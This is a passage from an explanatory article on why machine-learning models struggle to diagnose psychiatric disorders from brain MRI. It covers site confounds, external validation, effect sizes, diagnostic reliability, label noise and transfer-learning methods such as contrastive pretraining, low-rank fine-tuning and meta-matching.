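In a further experiment, the researchers avoided both problems by leaving out the cohorts without controls and selecting equal numbers of patients and controls from each of the others. They then mixed the cohorts across training and test groups again. Balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53%, even though the training data included scans from the same scanners. The smaller sample may have contributed to the drop, but most of the original result seems to have depended on recognising the cohort.

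These results apply to simple models and regional measurements, so a more detailed analysis might find something they missed. The deep network described at the start used finer maps from a larger ENIGMA sample, but it did no better at unfamiliar sites.

### Testing at other hospitals

Leave-one-site-out testing exposes a model that relies on recognising hospitals. Such a model may have learned that one hospital's scans came mostly from patients, but this doesn't help it classify scans from a hospital left out of its training data.

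The method needs many sites, each with a reasonable number of both patients and controls. The four ENIGMA cohorts without controls can't show whether a model wrongly labels healthy people as depressed. The smallest cohort had only 32 people, so its score could be far from the true value by chance.

External validation is stricter because it tests a finished model on data from elsewhere. Hospitals in one research collection may use similar protocols and entry criteria, so a model can pass a leave-one-site-out test and still fail outside the collection. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a radiologist's ratings of shrinkage in the temporal lobe, using 3,117 scans from dementia studies and memory clinics. The network performed well on scans made with protocols like those in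 its training data, but substantially worse on scans from clinics where the contrast between tissues differed. Training on a wider range of scanners and protocols helped. The researchers recommend testing on several outside groups, since a single group might happen to resemble the training data.

Neither method detects a confound that is present at every hospital. If patients move more than controls everywhere, a model that relies on movement will do better than chance everywhere. The same is true of medication. To find these confounds, researchers have to record them and either test for them directly, as Spisak did, or compare patients and controls who are matched on them.

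The autism challenge in the previous section shows that some models do work at new hospitals. In *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022) gave 146 entrants data from 1,150 people and tested the final models on hidden data from 967 others. A combination of the ten best entries had an AUC of 0.80. At one cut-off, it detected 88% of autistic people but mislabelled half the controls as autistic. Most of the winning entries used logistic regression or linear support vector machines. Deep networks did well on the public data but poorly on the hidden data.

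The hidden data included a Paris hospital that was not in the training set and had a weaker scanner than all the other sites. The ten best entries had a median AUC of 0.81 on that hospital's data, slightly higher than on the rest of the hidden data, so recognising hospitals can't explain their success. However, the controls in the hidden data were on average six years older than the autistic participants. The two groups were almost the same age in the training data, so the models had little reason to use age, but the imbalance may still have affected the score.

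After the challenge, Traut and colleagues tested the combined model on 628 people from a separate European project, and the AUC fell to 0.72. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance with so many people.

### When the patients themselves are different

A model can score lower at a new hospital without having relied on a confound, because a real sign of the illness may be weaker in that hospital's patients. Suppose a model detects schizophrenia from enlarged ventricles, and the new hospital mostly sees people in their first episode, whose ventricles have changed less. Correcting for the scanner would not help, but training on first-episode patients might.

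Traut and colleagues suspect that a change of this kind caused the drop in their study. The clearest difference they found was in IQ. Autistic participants averaged 99 in the European data and 106 in the training data, while controls averaged 104 and 113. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the European scans may have differed in other ways. One could test it by calculating the AUC for only those European participants whose IQs were similar to those in the training data. If that AUC returned to about 0.80, the change in population would be the likely cause.

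The study of diversity by Benkarim and colleagues, described earlier, provides more direct evidence that such differences affect prediction. Its 290 ABIDE participants were matched, so age, sex and site were of little use as shortcuts to the diagnosis. The researchers used their combined score to divide the participants into ten groups, then trained models on five groups and tested them on each of the other five, for all 252 possible choices of training groups. AUC tended to fall as the test group differed more from the training groups (correlation −0.67). When the groups were very different, the models tended to label most people as controls.

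The correlation was still −0.54 after regression and −0.60 after ComBat. Unfamiliar scanners may explain part of the effect, because the score included site.

In Benkarim and colleagues' second dataset, which had 126 people after matching, the correlation was positive (+0.41) instead of negative, possibly because over a third of the participants were female, compared with five of the 290 in the ABIDE sample. When the researchers analysed males and females separately, accuracy fell with greater difference in both groups, as it had in ABIDE. Both correlations are also less certain than the number of tests suggests, because the 252 choices reuse the same people many times.

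Confounding and population differences can also occur together. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* examined models that predict characteristics such as cognitive test scores from functional connectivity. The models tended to learn typical profiles of high and low scorers, including their social background, and to misclassify people who didn't fit them. Similarly, a model trained mostly on autistic boys might learn features of boys as well as of autism, which would make it less reliable for autistic girls, even at the hospital where researchers trained it.

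## How much of a diagnosis a brain scan can carry

A model trained on thousands of participants, with no data leakage and identical scanners at every hospital, might still diagnose poorly. The illness may change the brain too little to show in one person's scan. The diagnoses used as labels may be unreliable, so that even a perfect model would seem to make mistakes. Or the scan may contain enough information, but current models may fail to extract it. A better network would help only in this last case.

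### From a group difference to a classification

Studies of psychiatric illness usually report how much patients and controls differ on average. The effect size *d* is that difference divided by the spread within each group. To convert it to an AUC, suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that controls average 0 and patients average *d*. Pick one patient and one control at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of *d* and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The patient scores higher when this difference is above zero, which gives

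AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

The 2026 brain-age study from the first section, with 45,900 healthy controls, provides effect sizes for several disorders on one scale. It measures the brain-age gap, which is the age a model predicts from a structural scan minus the person's real age. A positive gap means the brain looks older than it is. The table converts the study's effect sizes to AUCs, with ranges based on their 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the balanced accuracy at the best cut-off, Φ(*d*/2).

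| Disorder | *d* | AUC | Range for AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.79 | 69% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 60% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.69 | 59% |
| Depression | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 56% |
| Autism | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.49 to 0.54 | 51% |
| ADHD | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 50% |

A balanced accuracy of 90% would require a *d* of 2.56, about nine times the figure for depression.

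Brain age is also a poor guide to which illness someone has, because schizophrenia and bipolar disorder shift it by nearly the same amount. Tobacco use disorder shifted it more than schizophrenia did (*d* = 0.72). The researchers did not account for patients who had both a psychiatric disorder and an addiction, so smoking may explain part of the psychiatric differences.

### Why one measure is not a ceiling

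A model can combine many weak measurements into a stronger one. If *k* measurements each have the same effect size *d* and are independent within each group, their sum has an effect size of *d*√*k*. Ten measurements with a *d* of 0.28 would give a combined *d* of 0.89 and raise the AUC from 0.58 to 0.73.

Brain measurements are rarely independent, though. If every pair has a correlation of *r* within each group, the effect size of the sum is

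*d* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

If every pair of measurements has a correlation of *r* = 0.3, ten measurements give 0.46, and adding more cannot raise this above 0.51. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, which leaves more room for improvement. A model can even use a measurement that the illness does not affect, by subtracting the variation it shares with a measurement that the illness does affect.

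Combining measurements can help a lot in diagnosing schizophrenia and autism. For schizophrenia, the linear model in the benchmark by Dufumier and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for brain age. For autism, brain age is almost useless, but the combined model from the autism challenge had an AUC of 0.72 on the European data.

### Depression in one carefully scanned cohort

The gain for depression has been smaller. Winter, Leenings and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder*, compared 861 patients with 948 controls from two German cities. For each type of scan, they picked the measurement that differed most between the groups. Even on these measurements, the groups overlapped by 87% to 95%, and each measurement classified only 54% to 56% of people correctly. The largest difference corresponds to a *d* of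 about 0.26, close to the brain-age figure.

In a follow-up study of nearly the same people, *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024) looked for combinations of measurements that would do better. They trained and tested 4 million models on 856 patients and 945 controls. Accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, depending on the scan and the method. The best result is close to the 61% that Flint and colleagues obtained on the 2018 competition data.

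Winter and colleagues avoided many of the problems described in earlier sections by using nested cross-validation, the same scanning protocol at both sites, and diagnoses from structured interviews. According to their preprint, the models included logistic regression, support vector machines and decision-tree methods. The scans covered brain anatomy, the physical connections between regions, activity at rest, and activity while people matched emotional faces. Functional connectivity at rest gave the best result for a single input and method, 61.5%, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.58. Combining measurements therefore roughly doubled a very small effect size.

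Combining different types of scan did not help. A single model using all of them reached at most 57.2% accuracy, and a majority vote among separate models reached 61.1%. Restricting the analysis to patients who were currently depressed, or who had had several episodes, also made little difference, although these groups were smaller (599 and 297 patients). For comparison, a questionnaire about childhood maltreatment classified 70.5% of people correctly, and one about social support 70.6%. Depression may affect how people answer such questions, so these results do not show that maltreatment or a lack of social support caused the illness.

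The models misclassified patients somewhat less often when clinicians rated their symptoms as more severe (correlation −0.20). They also misclassified patients less often when they took more medication (−0.21), so the models may partly have detected drug effects, or severe illness that led doctors to prescribe more.

Winter and colleagues did not test deep networks, which could in principle have found patterns that their models missed. The network tested on the larger ENIGMA sample gives little reason to expect this, since its accuracy was near chance on scans from hospitals not included in its training data. But ENIGMA pools scans from very different sites, and nobody has shown that a deep network would fail on scans as uniform as the German cohort's.

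### What more data could add

Predictions from brain scans often keep improving as the sample grows. In the UK Biobank comparison by Schulz and colleagues, a linear model's accuracy on handwritten digits rose by nearly 15 percentage points when the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 pictures, but by only 3.5 points from 1,000 to 8,000, as it approached its limit. On regional brain measurements, the second increase in sample size improved accuracy almost as much as the first, so the model had not yet begun to level off.

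Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024), in *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction*, extended this approach to cognitive and mental health characteristics. They projected that going from 1,000 to 1 million participants would improve prediction three- to ninefold, though no imaging collection is that large. Even with a million participants, they expected accuracy to remain "worryingly low", and they doubted that such large samples would be practical.

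They also found that combining types of scan often improved prediction as much as doubling the sample, whereas Winter and colleagues found that combining them did not help for depression. The two findings may be compatible. If doubling the sample would raise accuracy for depression by only one percentage point, the same gain from combining scans would be hard to detect among 1,801 people, where the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.

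Researchers can also improve the data by scanning each person for longer. A correlation between two brain regions is noisy when estimated from only a few minutes of data. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured how prediction accuracy depends on the number of people, *N*, and the minutes of scanning per person, *T*. Their formula has two error terms, one proportional to 1/*N* and the other to 1/(*NT*). For short scans, the 1/(*NT*) term dominates, so doubling the scan time helps nearly as much as doubling the number of people. Further increases in scan time eventually help little, because they do not reduce the 1/*N* term.

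In one dataset, with 14-minute scans of 200 people, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores was 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while extending the scans to 58 minutes raised it to 0.40. But recruiting people is expensive, and Ooi and colleagues found that 30-minute scans were on average the most cost-effective, saving 22% over 10-minute scans.

This is good evidence that many existing datasets contain less information than they could. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because most of the 76 characteristics that fitted the formula were not psychiatric diagnoses. In the two main datasets, only 52 of 96 characteristics could be predicted with a correlation above 0.1. A correlation of 0.45 explains only about 20% of the variation between people.

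Better use of existing scans can also help. Easley, Chen and colleagues tripled the accuracy of predicting reasoning ability compared with earlier work on UK Biobank by using richer functional MRI measurements, averaging the reasoning scores, and balancing their distribution. Some of the apparent weakness of brain scans may therefore come from noise in the measure being predicted.

### How often clinicians agree

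For a psychiatric classifier, that noise is in the diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes a test of how consistently clinicians applied the manual's criteria at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any previous diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

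A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites combined | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |

At a Houston site, the kappa for depression was 0.25 and 36% of the patients had the diagnosis. If one clinician diagnosed depression, the chance that the other did too was 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.52, or about half.

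The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* called the low figure for depression "obviously a problem". David Kupfer, head of the DSM-5 task force, partly defended the figure in Psychiatric News (2012). He noted that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so two clinicians who saw a patient at different times could disagree without either being wrong. He also thought the trials' focus on new diagnoses, which often occur alongside depression and anxiety, had lowered agreement.

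Changing symptoms cannot explain disagreement over a written case. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose two written cases each. Agreement was 0.48 on a scale comparable to kappa, and 66% of the diagnoses matched those chosen by a panel of experts. The share that matched was 88% for the depression case but only 37% to 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. The low agreement on depression in the field trials may therefore be due more to changing symptoms and complicated patients than to confusion about a typical case.

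Reliability also depends on the interview. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* cites a kappa of 0.87 for schizophrenia in field studies of the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, and attributes most of the gap from 0.46 to study design. Research teams often use structured interviews with fixed questions. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a meta-analysis in which one such interview had kappas of 0.61 to 0.81. So the labels in careful imaging studies are probably more reliable than the field trials suggest.

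### How wrong labels limit measured accuracy

Suppose a test set has 100 people labelled as patients and 100 labelled as controls, but 20 of the patients do not have the illness and 5 of the controls do. A perfect model would disagree with those 25 labels. Its sensitivity would appear to be 80%, its specificity 95% and its balanced accuracy 87.5%. A model that is truly right about 80% of people would score 72.5%. In general, if the errors in the labels are unrelated to the errors of the model,

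measured accuracy − 50% = (true accuracy − 50%) × (1 − *a* − *b*),

where both accuracies are balanced, and *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong labels among patients and controls.

Kappa gives a rough estimate of these shares. If half the people are ill and two clinicians make independent errors at the same rate *e*, kappa equals (1 − 2*e*)². A perfect model could then show an accuracy of at most (1 + √kappa)/2, which is 76% for a kappa of 0.28, 84% for 0.46 and 91% for 0.67. These limits are probably too low for the usual imaging study, because clinicians in the field trials had to sort psychiatric patients by diagnosis, which is harder than telling patients from healthy volunteers.

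In their preprint, Winter and colleagues estimated what their models would have scored with perfectly reliable labels. At an assumed kappa of 0.28, the score from functional connectivity rose from 61.5% to 71.8%. But that kappa is pessimistic for a study that used structured interviews. With kappas of 0.61 to 0.81, the same correction gives only 63% to 65%.

Wrong test labels are also unlikely to have made an excellent model look weak. For a model with a true accuracy of 90% to score 62%, the shares of patients and controls with the wrong label would have to add up to 70%, for example 60% of patients and 10% of controls. The two questionnaires scored over 70% on the same cohort, so a score that high was possible with these labels.

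The correction covers only errors in testing, but wrong labels also make training harder. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, examined the combined effect by adding random noise to people's ages and predicting the noisy ages from functional connectivity. Training on about 650 people whose ages had a reliability of 0.81 gave roughly the same accuracy as training on about 4,450 people whose ages had a reliability of 0.49. Larger samples always helped, but much less when the ages were noisy. Collecting thousands of extra scans with hasty diagnoses could therefore be a poor use of money.

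### Mixed groups and overlapping diagnoses

Even when clinicians agree on a diagnosis, the patients who receive it can be very different. The DSM requires at least five of nine symptoms for depression, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients may have only one in common. Patients can differ even on a shared symptom, since sleeping too little and sleeping too much count as the same one. If patients' brains differ too, a model that relies on a single pattern will miss some of them.

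Diagnoses also overlap. In the German cohort, 44% of the patients with depression had met the criteria for another disorder at some point, most often an anxiety disorder. At the Houston site in the DSM-5 trials, researchers selected patients for particular disorders based on earlier diagnoses or symptoms, and two clinicians then assessed each patient. At least one clinician diagnosed depression in 28 of the 57 patients selected for depression and in 26 of the 43 selected for PTSD. A model trained to separate depression from PTSD would have to put many of these patients in one class when they arguably belong in both.

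Some researchers are trying to use the scans themselves to find more uniform groups of patients. Applied Radiology's *Brain Imaging Identifies Depression Subtypes* describes a study of more than 1,000 patients that measured how far each person's functional connectivity differed from that of a healthy reference group, much as a growth chart compares a child's height with the norm. Such subtypes will be useful only if they reappear in new patients and predict something clinically relevant, such as response to treatment.

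### Competing explanations for the low accuracy

One explanation is that depression may have many small causes, which affect the brain in different places or in ways that MRI cannot detect. If so, accuracy should level off well below what is clinically useful, however many people researchers scan, and better labels or narrower groups should help only a little. The results from the German cohort fit this explanation well, but a single cohort of 1,801 people cannot show where accuracy would level off.

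If the diagnostic categories are the problem, models should do better at predicting narrower groups, individual symptoms or the later course of illness. A minority of patients may also have clearly abnormal scans. Suppose 30% of patients differ from controls by a *d* of 2 and the other 70% do not differ. The AUC would be 0.63, the same as if every patient differed by a *d* of 0.46. But at a cut-off that wrongly labels 5% of controls as patients, the model would detect 23% of patients in the first case and 12% in the second. Researchers could look for this difference in existing data. So far, dividing patients by sex, age or history of illness has not helped much, though nobody has ruled out subtypes that cut across these divisions.

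If the only problem is too little data or too much noise, accuracy should keep rising with more people and longer scans, and deep networks should eventually outperform linear models. For age, sex and some cognitive scores, accuracy has kept rising with more data, but studies disagree about whether deep networks do better. For depression, accuracy was 61% and 62% in the samples of roughly 1,800 people. It was no higher in the larger ENIGMA samples, but those came from many more hospitals and included only measures of brain anatomy. A fair test would increase the sample size without changing the type of scan, the recruitment or the way clinicians make the diagnosis.

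These explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance probably differs between disorders. Schizophrenia and autism show up in scans well enough for models to do clearly better than chance on new people. For depression, the largest problem currently seems to be a weak signal in standard scans, made somewhat worse by unreliable labels.

In October 2026, Keck School of Medicine of USC announced a project on over 94,000 functional scans. It could provide better evidence because it will compare eight conditions, including schizophrenia, depression and autism. With that many scans, researchers could check whether accuracy is still rising as more are added and whether the same brain differences appear under several diagnoses. However, analysing all the scans in the same way cannot lengthen existing scans or correct clinicians' wrong diagnoses.

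## How transfer learning works with brain scans

When a network performs poorly because its training set has too few patients, researchers can use transfer learning. In the first stage, called pretraining, they train the network on a large dataset for a different task, such as predicting age from the scans of 10,000 healthy people. They then adapt the network to a small set of patients and controls.

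Only the weights pass from the first stage to the second. Suppose the pretrained network has layers of filters that turn a scan into 320 numbers, and a last layer that turns those numbers into an age. The researchers keep the filters, which form the encoder. They replace the last layer with a new one, called the head, which starts with random weights and will turn the 320 numbers into a diagnosis. Because the second stage doesn't need the original scans, a hospital can use a network pretrained on data it could never obtain.

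### Why pretrained weights should help

The edge detectors in a network's early layers are useful for many tasks. *Transfer Learning Approaches for Neuroimaging Analysis* (Ardalan and Subbian, 2022) explains that a network with pretrained weights has such detectors from the start. A network with random weights has to learn them from the same 100 people whose scans it uses to learn the signs of the illness, and some of what it learns will be chance patterns in that group. Features learned from thousands of other people can't have been fitted to those patterns.

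*Deep Learning in Neuroimaging* (Smucny, Shi and Davidson, 2022) describes an experiment that used transfer learning to recognise from functional MRI what a person was doing during a memory task. After pretraining on six other tasks, a network needed only 40% of the training data to outperform one trained from scratch on all of it. Mental tasks change brain activity much more clearly than most psychiatric disorders do, so pretraining may reduce the data needed for diagnosis by less.

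Pretraining also changes where training starts. The loss is like a landscape in which each location is one setting of all the weights, the height is the error, and training moves downhill. Networks with different random starts tend to end up in different valleys, which is why the AUC fell when Petiton and colleagues blended the weights of two of them. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that networks with the same pretrained start stay in one valley and learn similar features. The slopes are also gentler near a pretrained start. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), a training step from pretrained weights lowered the loss slightly, while a step from random weights could change it drastically.

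When training stays within one low-loss region of the network's possible weights, the result depends less on chance, but this helps diagnosis only if that region contains a good diagnostic model. According to the survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), networks that start from the same pretrained weights also make similar mistakes.

Better features explain only part of the benefit of pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues cut images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of objects but keeps simple statistics such as typical brightness. Pretraining still helped somewhat. A network can therefore train better after pretraining even if it has learned nothing specific to the new task.

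### What different sources can teach

Everyday photographs are the least similar to brain scans, but they are easy to get. ImageNet, the standard collection, has more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. Ardalan and Subbian reviewed 50 neuroimaging studies and found that ImageNet was the most common source, used 19 times. Almost all of the studies reported better results with transfer learning than without, though researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

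A network trained on photographs can learn to detect edges and textures, but not how a brain is laid out in three dimensions. Its filters are two-dimensional, so researchers usually cut each scan into slices, which can also lead to the leakage described earlier. Chen, Ma and Zheng (2019), in *Med3D*, argue that training on video transfers poorly to scans because video's third dimension is time rather than space.

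Chen and colleagues trained a network called MedicalNet on 1,638 medical scans from eight public datasets. Of these, 746 were brain scans, showing either tumours or the hippocampus. The others showed organs such as the heart, liver and pancreas. The network learned segmentation, which means marking the voxels that belong to a particular organ or tumour. Each dataset had outlines for only one target, so in the liver scans the neighbouring pancreas was labelled as background. To avoid contradictory training signals, they gave the network one shared encoder and eight output branches, and discarded the branches after training.

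Starting from MedicalNet instead of random weights made training about ten times faster on new lung and liver tasks and improved accuracy by 3% to 20%. MedicalNet was pretrained on segmentation, which can teach a network to find boundaries and textures in three dimensions. But the task does little to make the network learn how much cortical thickness normally varies from person to person, which matters more for psychiatry.

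Scans of healthy brains are much closer to the task. Dufumier, Gori and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Continuous Proxy Meta-Data for 3D MRI Classification*, collected 10,000 of them from 13 public datasets and more than 70 scanners, and prepared them the same way as their patients' scans. A network can learn from these scans how brains differ with age and sex and how scans differ between machines, but not which differences indicate an illness. Healthy volunteers may also differ from patients in age. UK Biobank's imaging volunteers, for example, are middle-aged or older, while many psychiatric disorders begin in adolescence or early adulthood.

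An archive of routine hospital brain scans would include scans of ill people, from a realistic mixture of scanners and of varying quality. A network trained on it could learn to recognise strokes, tumours and severe brain shrinkage. But probably few of the scans would come with a careful psychiatric diagnosis.

Researchers can also train a model on several datasets in turn. In *Transfer Learning from Big data to Small Data*, Duchesnay planned to pretrain on more than 10,000 people from the general population, then on about 2,000 patients and controls. The last step would use cohorts of fewer than 500 patients to predict how each patient's illness would develop or respond to treatment. Such cohorts cost more than €10,000 per patient, which makes it hard to recruit the few thousand people that a reliable model would need without pretraining.

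### Pretraining tasks

Age and sex are convenient pretraining labels because almost every dataset records them. To predict age, a network has to measure features such as ventricle size and the amount of grey matter, which are also relevant to some psychiatric disorders. However, it can ignore any feature that doesn't change with age.

Self-supervised tasks need no labels. In masked autoencoding, the computer hides parts of each scan and the network fills them in. If *m* voxels are hidden, a typical loss is

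(1/*m*) × (sum over the hidden voxels of (true brightness − predicted brightness)²).

To fill in a missing left hippocampus, the network could use the right one and the surrounding tissue, so it has to learn how parts of the brain relate. Dufumier and colleagues describe several variations, such as putting shuffled pieces back in order or working out how far an image has been rotated. A possible weakness of filling in missing regions is that every hidden voxel counts equally. If a disorder makes the hippocampus a few percent smaller, a network that doesn't reproduce the difference will have almost the same loss as one that does.

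Contrastive learning compares whole scans. The computer makes two altered copies of each scan, for example by blacking out a random patch in each copy. The encoder turns every copy into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar when the copies come from the same scan and less similar when they come from different people. The encoder learns to ignore the alterations and keep whatever distinguishes one person from another.

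For a batch of people, let *s*(*i*, *k*) be the similarity between person *i*'s first copy and person *k*'s second copy. The similarity runs from −1 to 1 before Dufumier and colleagues divide it by 0.1 to sharpen the differences. The formula turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

*p*(*i*, *k*) = e^(*s*(*i*, *k*)) / Σⱼ e^(*s*(*i*, *j*)).

The ordinary contrastive loss for person *i* is −log *p*(*i*, *i*), which is low when nearly all of the share goes to that person's own second copy. Everyone else counts as equally different. Dufumier and colleagues point out that this makes little sense for brains, since two young healthy people should be more alike than a young and an old one. Their age-aware loss is

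loss for *i* = −Σₖ [*w*(*i*, *k*) / Σⱼ *w*(*i*, *j*)] × log *p*(*i*, *k*).

(The published version has an extra factor that only shifts the loss by a constant.) The weight *w*(*i*, *k*) depends on the difference between the two ages, *y*. In its usual form it is

*w*(*i*, *k*) = e^(−(*yᵢ* − *yₖ*)² / (2*σ*²)),

where *σ* sets how close two ages must be to count as similar. Dufumier and colleagues used 5 years.

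For three people aged 20, 22 and 70, the weight between the two youngest is e^(−4/50) = 0.92. The weight between the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old is e^(−2500/50), which is practically zero. Each person's weight with themselves is 1. Dividing each weight by the total for its row gives the target share in the loss.

| First copy from | Second copy: age 20 | Second copy: age 22 | Second copy: age 70 |
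|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Age 22 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Age 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the 20-year-old's first copy has a similarity of 0.9 with their own second copy and 0.5 with each of the others. Dividing by 0.1 gives scores of 9, 5 and 5, which correspond to shares of 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. The age-aware loss is about 2.0, because the 22-year-old's share is far below the target of 0.48. If training raises the similarity with the 22-year-old to 0.9, the shares become 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the loss falls to 0.7. The same change would raise the ordinary contrastive loss from 0.04 to 0.7, so ordinary training would push the two young people apart.

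The age-aware loss might also remove useful information. It rewards the network for giving people of the same age similar numbers, but a patient and a control of the same age may differ in the very features this suppresses. However, in several disorders brains look slightly older than they are, so features related to age carry some diagnostic information.

Barbano, Brunello and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomical foundation models for brain MRIs*, tried to make the comparison less dependent on age by adding a second loss, in which similarity depends on the thickness, surface area and grey-matter volume of cortical regions. Standard software can calculate these from the scan, so the method needs no extra labels.

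### Adapting the network to patients

In full fine-tuning, researchers continue to train every weight, usually in small steps. The 3D DenseNet121 described earlier has 11.2 million weights, so it can still memorise the scans of 100 patients. Only its pretrained starting point and the limited amount of training reduce that risk.

Researchers can instead freeze the encoder and train only a linear head, which amounts to logistic regression on features learned from someone else's data. If the encoder produces 320 features, a two-way decision needs 321 parameters: 320 weights and one constant. This greatly reduces the risk of overfitting but doesn't remove it. With 100 people, 321 parameters are still enough to fit almost any list of labels, so the head needs a penalty on large weights. Because a frozen encoder can't learn from the new scans, the head also can't recover a sign of the illness if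 pretraining discarded it.

Low-rank updates are a compromise. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and therefore a 512 × 512 matrix *W* of 262,144 weights. Researchers freeze *W* and add the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

At rank 4, *A* has 4 rows and 512 columns, and *B* has 512 rows and 4 columns. Together they have 4 × 512 + 512 × 4 = 4,096 trained weights, one sixty-fourth of the original number. *A* reduces the 512 inputs to four weighted sums, and *B* distributes those sums over the 512 outputs. The layer can therefore learn to respond to four new combinations of its inputs, while the rest of its behaviour stays unchanged.

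Kao, Rho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning of 3D Convolutional Foundation Models for ADHD Classification*, applied low-rank (rank-4) updates to a network pretrained on 11,467 CT images of lesions. This cut the number of trained weights from 185.57 million to 1.64 million, but with only 129 participants, there were still about 12,700 trained weights per person. The AUC was nearly the same as with full fine-tuning (0.716 against 0.711). They chose the low-rank version for its validation AUC and did not describe a separate test set. The study shows that low-rank updates are feasible in a 3D network, but it provides little evidence on whether they prevent overfitting.

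Training fewer weights generally makes results vary less from one small sample to another, but it also makes them depend more on the pretraining. Freezing the encoder is therefore most attractive when patients are very scarce and the pretraining data resemble their scans. The case for fine-tuning is stronger with more patients or less suitable pretraining data. Ardalan and Subbian's review doesn't settle the choice, since they found good results both for fine-tuning all layers and for freezing the filters.

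### Pooling and multi-task training

Unlike transfer learning, pooling data from several hospitals increases the number of patients. But the hospitals have to share their scans or measurements, and pooling can introduce the site differences that inflated the results in the ENIGMA depression benchmark.

In multi-task training, one network learns several tasks at once, such as recognising schizophrenia and recognising autism. The tasks share an encoder but have separate heads, and training reduces the sum of their losses. In transfer learning, the network finishes training on the first task before it starts on the second. Researchers can combine the two methods, as Chen and colleagues did when they pretrained MedicalNet on eight tasks at once.

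### Meta-matching

In meta-matching, researchers pretrain one network to predict many traits from brain scans, then look for the traits that are most useful for predicting a new one in a small sample. This can work because many traits are correlated. If a small study measures a type of memory that UK Biobank never tested, one of UK Biobank's reasoning tests may be a good substitute.

Wulan, An and colleagues (2024), in *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data*, pretrained the 3D network by Peng and colleagues to predict 67 traits from the scans of 36,461 people in UK Biobank. To adapt it to a new trait, they ran the network on a small sample, kept whichever of its 67 outputs best predicted that trait, and fine-tuned the last two layers. In their version of ordinary transfer learning, they fine-tuned the same two layers but gave the last one random starting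 weights. They also tried a variant called stacking, which leaves the network unchanged and trains a small model to combine its best predictions.

The first version of meta-matching, published in 2022, used functional connectivity. In tests on young adults, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with actual scores after it was adapted using data from 100 people. A standard method trained only on those 100 people reached 0.11. Meta-matching explained 4.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.5% for the standard method, a large relative gain that still left most of the variation unexplained.

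When Wulan and colleagues adapted models to structural scans from 100 young adults, meta-matching explained 136% more of the variation in traits than ordinary transfer learning. The average gain over 35 traits was 2.6 percentage points, which implies that the share of variation explained rose from about 1.9% to 4.5%. Results for individual traits ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 17.6. The researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance because the calculation would have taken about two months.

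Ordinary transfer learning did worse on correlation than a penalised linear model that used about 165 anatomical measurements. Meta-matching did better than both. So a 3D network pretrained on tens of thousands of people can still do worse than a linear model if researchers adapt it badly.

With 10 people, no method predicted actual scores better than guessing the average. Even with 200, the average share of variation explained was below 10%. Wulan and colleagues found that meta-matching helped most when the new trait was strongly correlated with one of the pretraining traits. This may limit its use in psychiatry, because the 67 pretraining traits did not include UK Biobank's many yes-or-no questions about mental health.

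A later version, *Multilayer meta-matching*, draws on five datasets of 862 to 36,834 people and performs better than the original. Pope, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Coupling and Longitudinal Outcome Prediction in First-Episode Psychosis*, tested whether it could predict how patients' symptoms and daily functioning would change over 6 and 12 months. Neither it nor two standard methods predicted either outcome significantly. Each model used data from fewer than 50 patients, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Pope and colleagues note that the same pretrained model had significantly predicted cognitive test scores in several psychiatric groups. Cognitive ability is much closer to the traits used in pretraining than recovery from psychosis is.

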